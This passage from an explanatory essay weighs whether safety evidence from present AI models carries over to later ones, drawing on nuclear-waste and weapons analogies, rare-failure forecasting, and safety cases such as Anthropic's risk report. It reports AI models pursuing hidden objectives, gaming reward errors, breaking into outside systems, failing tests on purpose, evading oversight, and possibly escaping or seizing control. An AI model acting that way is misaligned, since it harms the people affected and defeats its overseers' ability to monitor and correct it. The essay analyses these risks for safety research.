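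In another check in the 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory reported finding chlorine-36 from atmospheric nuclear tests in the tunnel at Yucca Mountain. If they were right, some rainwater had travelled hundreds of metres down through the rock in about fifty years, much faster than earlier models had predicted. A later study did not reproduce the finding, and scientists never fully settled the disagreement. The check was still a real test of the model because the modellers had not used this evidence to build it.

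In 2014, after the government had stopped funding the project, the staff of the US nuclear regulator concluded that the design would meet the radiation limits. The staff's judgement may well be correct, but nobody has a record of million-year predictions to compare it with. Oreskes and colleagues warn that, given enough time, changes in the geology of the site are almost certain.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

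The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test on 23 September 1992. Every year since the mid-1990s, the heads of its weapons laboratories and the commander of its nuclear forces have assessed whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. They have never had enough explosive tests to establish some of the safety claims directly. One long-standing requirement is that if an accident sets off the weapon's chemical explosive at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion must be at most one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three million tests, but the country has conducted only 1,030 nuclear tests of all kinds.

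The laboratories now take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing, and they compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. They feed the results into computer models that they have checked against data from the old nuclear tests. They assume these models still work for weapons that have aged or contain replacement parts, but they have mostly stayed close to designs they tested before 1992, which is consistent with Cartwright's rule about boundaries.

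To study how plutonium ages, the US weapons laboratories mixed a faster-decaying form of it into samples of the ordinary metal, so that decades of radiation damage built up in a few years. This method assumes that fast damage has the same effects as slow damage, which the laboratories could partly check by comparing the samples with plutonium that was several decades old. In 2006 JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the work and concluded that the plutonium cores of most types of weapon would last at least a century. The two main design laboratories also review each other's weapons.

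Weapons designers have another advantage because before 1992 they could compare their predictions with actual explosions. In 1954, for example, they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, when in fact it reacted strongly. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers corrected their models, but they can no longer check them against explosions.

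The US government may change its policy on nuclear testing. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Soon afterwards, in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) discussed how unclear the order was, since the Department of Energy already tests weapons in many ways without exploding them. A State Department official later told the Senate that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, according to Defense Daily's *State Department Arms Control Chief*.

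In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that there was still no technical need for explosive nuclear tests and that the officials responsible had again certified the weapons. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also reported that he thought the president might have other reasons to order a test (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, set off an underground explosion in Nevada. The agency described it as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

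Wright's statement carries some weight because he works for the president who ordered the testing, but the laboratory heads are judging their own laboratories' work. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, also reports a strategic argument against testing from experts, who think other countries would resume testing too and could then catch up with what the United States already knows.

### Three conditions for a convincing extrapolation

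The arguments about the Earth's core and the old weapons are more convincing than those about string theory and dumb holes, largely because they come closer to meeting three conditions.

The first condition is that the tested and untested systems share a known mechanism. Researchers have good evidence that Earth's core and the sample in the press are both mostly iron, and that pressure and heat affect iron the same way in both. Physicists have much less evidence that fluids and black holes share a mechanism. Someone who studies deception by training an AI model to deceive would need evidence that later models deceive for the same reason. Even when researchers understand a mechanism well, they can miss part of it, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.

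The lines of evidence should also be independent, so that no single mistake would undermine all of them. Experiments on ten fluids are not ten independent lines of evidence about black holes, because they all depend on the assumption that fluids behave like black holes in the relevant way. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, an error in the corrosion tests would not have affected the measurements of chlorine-36.

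The remaining condition is a record of earlier extrapolations that people later tested. The record has to include the failures, and the earlier extrapolations have to be about as large as the new one. Weapons designers had such a record for new designs, though not for very old weapons. Groundwater modellers also have one, but it weakens the case for trusting their predictions. To build a record for AI models, developers would have to write down what they expect of each new model before they test it, because it is too easy to explain a result as expected afterwards. A record of small improvements between models that all work for an hour would be weak evidence about N, which will work for days.

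## Experiments on present AI systems as evidence about later ones

Some AI developers have begun to record their predictions about a new model and compare them with what happens after release. The argument from M to N requires records of this kind. Other researchers have tested separate steps of the argument, such as the step from a thousand trials to a hundred thousand uses. These experiments are evidence about N only to the extent that findings about one generation of models hold for the next, and researchers disagree about how far they do.

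### How far findings carry over

Some alignment researchers think that experiments provide weaker evidence in their field than in most sciences, because nobody can run one on the future systems that worry them most. A chemist can usually make the molecule that a theory describes, but a researcher with a theory about later AI systems can only study present ones or reason about the later ones without an experiment.

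Theoretical computer scientists can show that a problem has no solution by showing that anyone who could solve it could also solve an easier problem known to have none. Similarly, suppose that a method of keeping models honest fails on a present model, M, and that keeping a later model, N, honest is at least as hard. The method will then fail on N too, whereas success on M wouldn't show that it will work on N. Keeping N honest may in fact be easier, since a more capable model might misunderstand fewer instructions. But for anyone who assumes it is at least as hard, failures on M are stronger evidence about N than successes on M.

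The developer might hope to justify confidence in N by checking everything N proposes to do, by understanding how N reaches its decisions, or by running N on many similar tasks without problems. Pessimists doubt any of these methods will work for a very capable system. People may not understand its plans, researchers still know little about how models work internally, and the tasks that are safe to try may be too different from the one that matters.

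In his series of posts *More Is Different for AI*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt takes a position between the pessimists and the people who trust experiments. Steinhardt (2022) observes in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* that models often acquire abilities nobody designed, simply because developers made them larger. Most people predict how AI will fail by comparing it with existing models or with humans. He recommends thought experiments as a third basis, because some important failures may not occur in any existing system. He works through one in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, and warns in the series overview that new failures might appear too quickly for us to wait for them safely.

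However, Steinhardt also thinks we can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones, and calls this his biggest disagreement with the more philosophical side of the field. In *Anchor Weights for ML* he gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Six other comparisons, including evolution and humans, get 1.7 between them, so current machine learning has 37 per cent of the total weight. He says the right weights depend on the question.

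His two claims are compatible because a finding can still hold after a trend ends. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. Networks have since gained abilities that nobody could have predicted from the models of 2013, but they are still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

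Biologists have had similar success across much bigger differences. Much of what they know about how human cells control their genes began with work on bacteria. But some findings about bacteria, such as that they reproduce by splitting in two, don't hold for humans. Biologists could tell which findings carried over by studying humans, whereas the developer cannot yet study N.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

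When a safety test finds nothing, it is hard to know whether there was anything to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers to look for it. They taught the model about supposed errors in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some it had not been trained to exploit.

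Four teams then audited the model without knowing what its objective was. Three found it, and all three could examine the model's internals and training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers. This is good evidence that an audit can work and that access matters, although four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

To apply the result to N, the developer has to assume that accidental flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, but they may be harder to find. Marks and colleagues had put documents describing the scoring errors into the training data, and auditors could search for those documents. An accidental flaw might leave none.

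The assumption makes a practical difference. Suppose the developer gives N a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw, and audits never raise false alarms. A clean result reduces that chance to about 6 per cent if the audit detects such flaws three quarters of the time, but only to about 16 per cent if it detects them a quarter of the time.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures too rare to show up in the tests.

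The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

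Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, the forecast assumes that

−ln Q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the tests. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. For example, suppose that the most effective query in a hundred works one time in 100 million, and the most effective in a thousand works one time in a million. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −8 to −6, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it twice more gives −4.5 and then about −3.4. The most effective query in 100,000 should therefore work about one time in 2,400.

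Small probabilities also add up across queries. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent.

To test their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of several dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

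Accuracy to within a factor of ten is a considerable achievement for a failure that never occurred in the tests. The earlier table of priors showed that 3,000 clean trials cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues can do better because they look at how close the model came to failing and assume a particular shape for the distribution of rare cases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this shape under fairly general conditions, but a small test may contain too few extreme queries to reveal it.

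The other assumption is that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. This held in the experiment because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. In actual use, attackers and untested languages would break it, as they do for the rule of three. The method therefore supports using a few uses of M to predict many similar uses of M, but it provides no evidence about N.

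### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the old model.
2. Remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write one instead.
3. Use another model to count how often the new answers show each kind of misbehaviour.
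4. After release, count the same things in the new model's real conversations and compare.

They applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

The simulation predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods, the simulation got the direction right in 12 cases out of 13 and the usual tests in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve. Models also took the simulated conversations for tests about as rarely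 as they did real ones, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they were being tested.

Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts with the simplest possible forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation's average score was no better, although they had predicted it would be. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 where behaviour had changed a lot but only 3 of the 9 where it had hardly changed.

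The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to look something up. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why the forecasts were wrong, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation, for example because a simulated web search did not work like a real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore contributed much less to the error than flaws in the simulation, at least over the few months between two releases.

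These results bear on both of the developer's linking premises. The simulation uses the new model itself, so it requires no premise connecting one model to another, only the premise that the simulated conditions resemble real ones, which OpenAI could check afterwards. But the developer cannot simulate N before training it. At that stage it has only something like the simplest forecast, that N will behave as M did. For GPT-5.4, that forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for 9 kinds of misbehaviour and off by more for the other 11. A factor of 1.5 may be tolerable for small, common harms, but it is a large error for two models in the same series that people used in much the same way.

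The record also covers a narrow range of uses. In their main study, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, conversations with business customers, and those from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They simulated only one answer at a time. They report promising results for agents that use tools heavily, but N will work alone for days, and a mistake on the first day could affect everything it does on the second. They also set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000, so they would almost certainly miss an accident that happens once in a hundred million uses. They recommend keeping traditional tests for such rare risks.

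After several incidents with a model that works for longer, OpenAI stopped using it internally and built new tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging because the tests reflected the length of real tasks. However, the company also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the test results could have predicted.

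Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's study of its own products, using conversations that outsiders cannot see. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask whether independent researchers could make similar forecasts from public conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on the public WildChat dataset were less accurate but still informative. Outsiders could therefore repeat part of the work, but would still need OpenAI's figures to check their forecasts after release.

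### Stronger models than their supervisors

People can score a forecast only if they can recognise misbehaviour. This gets harder as models become more capable than the people and models that check them.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model as a stand-in for a human supervising a superhuman model. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an additional training technique, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and therefore much better than its supervisor. The experiment suggested that a strong model can learn the task a weak supervisor intends rather than copy the supervisor's errors. Applying this result to superhuman models assumes that human supervisors would make the same sort of errors as GPT-2, which is doubtful because people have different weaknesses.

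Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), measured how supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between a supervisor and the model it supervises grows. They had models play four games in these two roles. In one, a model hid a security flaw in a program and another tried to find it. They measured ability by Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Their estimates were 52 per cent for a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three.

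The differences between the games matter as much as the low figures. A developer who had tested supervision only in the debate game would have been far too optimistic about finding security flaws. To apply any of these curves to N, the developer has to choose the game that most resembles supervising N and assume that the curve keeps its shape for models stronger than any in the experiment.

### Research that experiments cannot grade

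The experiments described so far had answers that someone could check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI to automate alignment research, argues that part of the field lacks such answers. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Other research resembles ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and test those interpretations with more experiments. He puts the audit by Marks and colleagues and the work of Burns and colleagues in this second group. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

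Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people must judge it without tests or mathematical checks, regardless of how much thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A proposal for controlling systems that nobody can build yet does count if people must judge it before any test is possible, and so does an overall strategy for AI safety. Carlsmith thinks people have a rather poor record of evaluating such work, since philosophers and forecasters of the distant future disagree far more persistently than physicists do.

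In other sciences, too, somebody has to think of what could be wrong with a measurement. If two biologists measure the same process by different methods and get 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds, one method may be measuring something else. Once someone suggests this, the biologists can usually test it. It is harder to show that nobody has overlooked anything. A developer can check any error that an AI system points out in the case for N, but if the system finds none, the developer still does not know whether the case is sound.

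Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly optimistic about experiments. He thinks they may be enough to produce AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that these systems could then help with the conceptual part. To study how far to trust such systems, researchers could rank problems by difficulty, train a model on level 1, and test whether it also does well on level 2. Success would be evidence that it will do well on level 3, where nobody can grade the answers. The linking premise is that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. This premise fails if the model behaves well only where it predicts that people will check.

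The argument connecting the experiments to N is itself partly conceptual. Researchers can measure how often audits find planted flaws, but they have to argue about whether accidental flaws are similar. Carlsmith makes the related point that even a case for a safe automated researcher requires combining different kinds of evidence into one accurate judgement of risk.

### When failure stops being harmless

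A developer that keeps extending what its models may do will eventually give one of them a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The developer can train and test a model only on what he calls safe inputs, situations where bad behaviour would do limited harm. The developer then relies on the model to behave well on dangerous inputs, where bad behaviour could lead to people losing control of it. If the model misbehaves there, nobody can correct the mistake and try again.

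Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. So the fact that a situation is new and dangerous does not by itself make prediction impossible.

Both examples depend on a lot of other knowledge. Carlsmith knows how friends generally behave, including friends who have had the chance to kill someone. NASA had rehearsed almost every part of the landing. Two months earlier, in May 1969, the Apollo 10 crew had flown a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. But it can be hard to tell which tests are safe. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

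Carlsmith lists several further difficulties for AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether a model behaved well, even on safe inputs, or may be unable to correct behavior they know is bad. They also understand little of what happens inside their models. As models become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test. For example, a model that can break into most computer systems is dangerous to test on an ordinary network.

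Models may also behave well for different reasons than people do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, but can still be reliable enough for practical use, including on images unlike those in their training. He thinks AI systems with strange motives might be similarly reliable. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on this when the systems are smarter than humans and have an opportunity to seize power.

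### Many small steps

A developer might reply that it can give each model slightly more ability and freedom than the last, so that every success supports the next step. Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says that if a model behaves well the first time it faces a dangerous input, that is meaningful evidence for the developer's approach. But each later step to new dangerous inputs also has to succeed the first time.

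The reply is strongest when the steps are alike and the developer tests each model before building on it. Without those tests, small changes can accumulate. If a kind of misbehaviour becomes at most 1.5 times as common with each new model, it could be about 58 times as common after ten models (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58). A developer who retests every model bases each prediction on the latest figures, so the error in any one prediction stays small.

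The developer also has to count the right successes. Suppose ten models have all behaved well in use, but four of them failed their first safety tests and needed repairs before release. By Laplace's rule, ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12, or 92 per cent, that the next model will also behave well after testing and repair. If the next step leaves no chance to make repairs, only the six models that passed their first safety tests count as successes, and the probability falls to 7/12, or 58 per cent. GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a failure by this second method, even though OpenAI never released it.

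The reply is weakest when the new step differs in kind from the earlier ones. Suppose a hundred small steps succeed, but none gives the model a real chance of seizing control. By the earlier theorem about hypotheses that tests cannot distinguish, these successes are no evidence against the hypothesis that the model misbehaves only when it has such a chance.

Intermediate steps can still help if the tendency to misbehave grows with the opportunity. A model that would take a large opportunity for harm might sometimes take a small one, such as reading a file it had no permission to open. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, first used a forbidden message board. The developer could give a model many small opportunities, in settings where the harm would be limited, and count how often it takes them. If it took none, that would be evidence that it would not take larger ones, to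 the extent that earlier models which misbehaved in large ways had also misbehaved in small ones.

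## Safety cases, formal proofs and staged use

Even if N takes none of these small opportunities for harm, the developer still relies on a linking premise that nobody can test in advance. The developer can write the premise down for others to challenge, look for a proof of safety that does not need it, or limit N's first uses so that little depends on whether the premise is true.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

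A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. For example, Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

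Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual format. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, the evidence consists of things like test results, and the argument is the rule that connects them. Linking premises therefore belong in the argument. Part of a case for N might look like this:

- **Claim:** N will not copy itself out of the company's network during a week of unsupervised work.
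- **Argument:** N would need a password that it does not have, and a model like N cannot get one in a week.
- **Evidence:** M tried to get the password 500 times and failed every time.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. One defeater here is that N may be better than M at stealing passwords. Another is that M may have failed on purpose. If it did, the 500 failures are no longer a reason to think that N can't escape, though that wouldn't show that N can. Engineers using a method called eliminative argumentation list the defeaters they can think of and try to rule out each one. Their confidence should grow as they succeed, although they can never be sure that the list is complete.

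People can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. He also found that most people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which they treated as a reason not to look for defeaters.

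### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments AI developers might use into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not cause one even if it could. If a model is too advanced for people to assess, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has good reason to trust. An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable. A model's failure to steal a password may be excellent evidence about that model but almost useless as evidence about a more capable one.

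Lee and colleagues argue that listing hazards before building a system, as traditional safety engineers try to do, does not work for AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They propose that developers keep revising the safety case as tests and monitoring reveal new abilities and failures. They also note that AI developers often have no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so developers argue instead that a system is no worse than what it replaces. In their worked example, a system helps a government evaluate tenders, and people can compare it with the old procedure. N has no predecessor that worked alone for days, so its developer has nothing comparable to measure it against.

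A safety case that changes with every discovery can become impossible to refute. If the developer responds to each new failure by adding a safeguard, the case will always fit the evidence so far. The developer can reduce this problem by writing down in advance which findings would make it withdraw the claim.

A more ambitious proposal came from Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. They sketched a case for a model that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the model through debate, a method in which one copy of the model gives an answer, another copy points out flaws, and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can still recognise it when somebody points it out. The case depends on four claims:

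1. The model has become good at the debating game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The model will not become much less honest during use, because the developer continues to train it.
4. The model works in a setting where a few errors do no great harm.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established these claims, and they list the problems researchers would still have to solve. A model might avoid certain answers during training so that training never changes how it would give them. A dishonest debater might produce an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Human judges might also repeatedly make the same mistake, which the model would learn to exploit. The fourth claim excludes the most dangerous uses because a single act of sabotage there could be catastrophic.

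### Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. That report mainly covers two other models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", as they stood on 15 July. The rating of Opus 5.5 therefore depends on a premise linking it to those models.

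Anthropic has been more explicit about such premises in the past. Anthropic (2025) listed the conditions under which its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats this extension to future models as a separate claim. Stating the conditions was good practice because later models could then be checked against them and fail. In July 2026 Anthropic instead compared models directly, arguing in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk.

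Anthropic makes eight claims in the August report, including that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is unlikely. It also claims that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from any misalignment, that it has considered the right dangers, and that nobody is likely to have built misalignment into the models on purpose. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic in effect multiplies together the chance that it exists, the harm it would do if unchecked, and the chance that the safeguards fail.

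The main premises behind the rating of Opus 5.5 differ in how much testing supports them:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 misbehaves less than recent Claude models in Anthropic's behavioural audit | Tested |
| Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its records | Partly tested |
| The models are not good at evading oversight | Partly tested, partly assumed |
| Opus 5.5 is similar enough to the models in the August report | Partly tested, partly assumed |
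| The models behave in the audit as they do in use | Mostly assumed |
| Anthropic has thought of every serious way for misalignment to cause a catastrophe | Judged |
| Nobody has deliberately built misalignment into the models | Judged |
| Together, these premises make the risk "low" | Judged |

The audit consists of roughly 2,000 simulated situations, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits people had set for it. These results are evidence of improvement, but even if all 2,000 situations had been independent and the model had behaved perfectly, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates above about one in 670.

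An episode from the same summer tested the premise that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

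The larger search makes the premise more plausible, as long as Claude is a reliable judge of other Claude models. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic's investigation found no sign that the models in these incidents had tried to evade oversight. So Anthropic overlooked an incident for months even though the model apparently did not try to hide it. Anthropic also told investors in its October share filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

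The August report lists four limitations, each a defeater. The models may be better at evading oversight than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger, they may recognise tests more often, and some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also worries that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think. If so, they could exploit gaps in it.

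These defeaters are serious because several of Anthropic's claims depend on the same premise, that models can't hide misalignment. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". That would be sensible if the reasons were independent, but the experience with earlier models and the behavioural audit are both much weaker evidence if models can hide misalignment.

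Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being badly misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of two checks. If the checks are independent, passing both reduces the chance that the model is misaligned to about 0.4 per cent. If a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the other, the chance falls only to about 2.2 per cent.

METR, an outside organization, has reviewed two sections of the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of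 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems that automate AI research. There, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also describes METR as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low. A written case lets a reviewer reject one step and still accept the conclusion for other reasons.

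### Cases for unfinished models

Anthropic could test Opus 5.5 itself before rating it. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before certain frontier training runs continue, when the model is still unfinished. The developer can test a partly trained N, which is a much closer stand-in for the finished model than M is. But N could still gain a dangerous ability between tests, most likely if abilities change suddenly with scale.

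OpenAI had already tried something similar in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It also kept many tasks involving its Astra models on hold until it had moved them to computers that met a stricter security standard. Engineers can check whether a computer meets a security standard, but "more evidence of alignment" doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A safety case for a training run would have to define that threshold.

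### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might want the developer to replace words like "unlikely" with probabilities. This can show that a case is fairly weak even though every premise looks strong. Suppose a case needs eight premises and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each. If they are independent, the probability that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two premises are ever false together, to 95 per cent, if they are always true or false together.

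The system may still be safe if a premise is false, so these figures are not the probability of safety. They also leave out defeaters that nobody thought of. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the methods engineers had proposed for calculating confidence in such arguments. In 2017 they reported that the methods could produce implausible results, and that the engineers had mostly supported them with a worked example rather than evidence that they work in practice. Numbers are still useful for finding which premise matters most, even if nobody should trust the final figure. The developer can change one probability at a time and see how much that figure changes.

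### Guaranteed safe AI

If the developer could prove that N is safe, it would need much less evidence about how N resembles M. In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
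- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof may also put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of excluding it altogether.

As a simple example, suppose N controls the tap on a water tank. The tank holds 1,000 litres, and the tap adds at most 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The developer installs a device that shuts the tap whenever the tank contains more than 995 litres. If the tank starts below its limit, it never overflows, because each minute either the tap is shut or there is room for 5 more litres.

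The proof does not depend on how N works, what its goals are or how it behaved in tests. It therefore shows that M, N and any later model would be unable to flood the room, even a model that behaves well only under test. None of the tests described earlier could give the developer this kind of assurance.

### Dickson's objection

But if the tank stands outdoors, rain could make it overflow. The proof would still be valid, because it assumed that only the tap could fill the tank. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the best we can hope for in the physical world is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it. For some of the worst dangers, we can't make even a rough approximation. To prove that N will never help to create a deadly virus, for example, the developer would need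 a model that predicts what an unfamiliar piece of DNA will do in a human body.

As with the earlier analysis of M's passwords, the chance of a mistake limits what the developer can conclude. If the proof puts the probability of harm at ε or less in an accurate world model, and the probability that the model is seriously wrong is δ, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

The developer cannot guarantee a probability of harm below δ, however small ε is. It has replaced the premise linking M to N with one linking the world model to the world, and that premise also needs support from observation.

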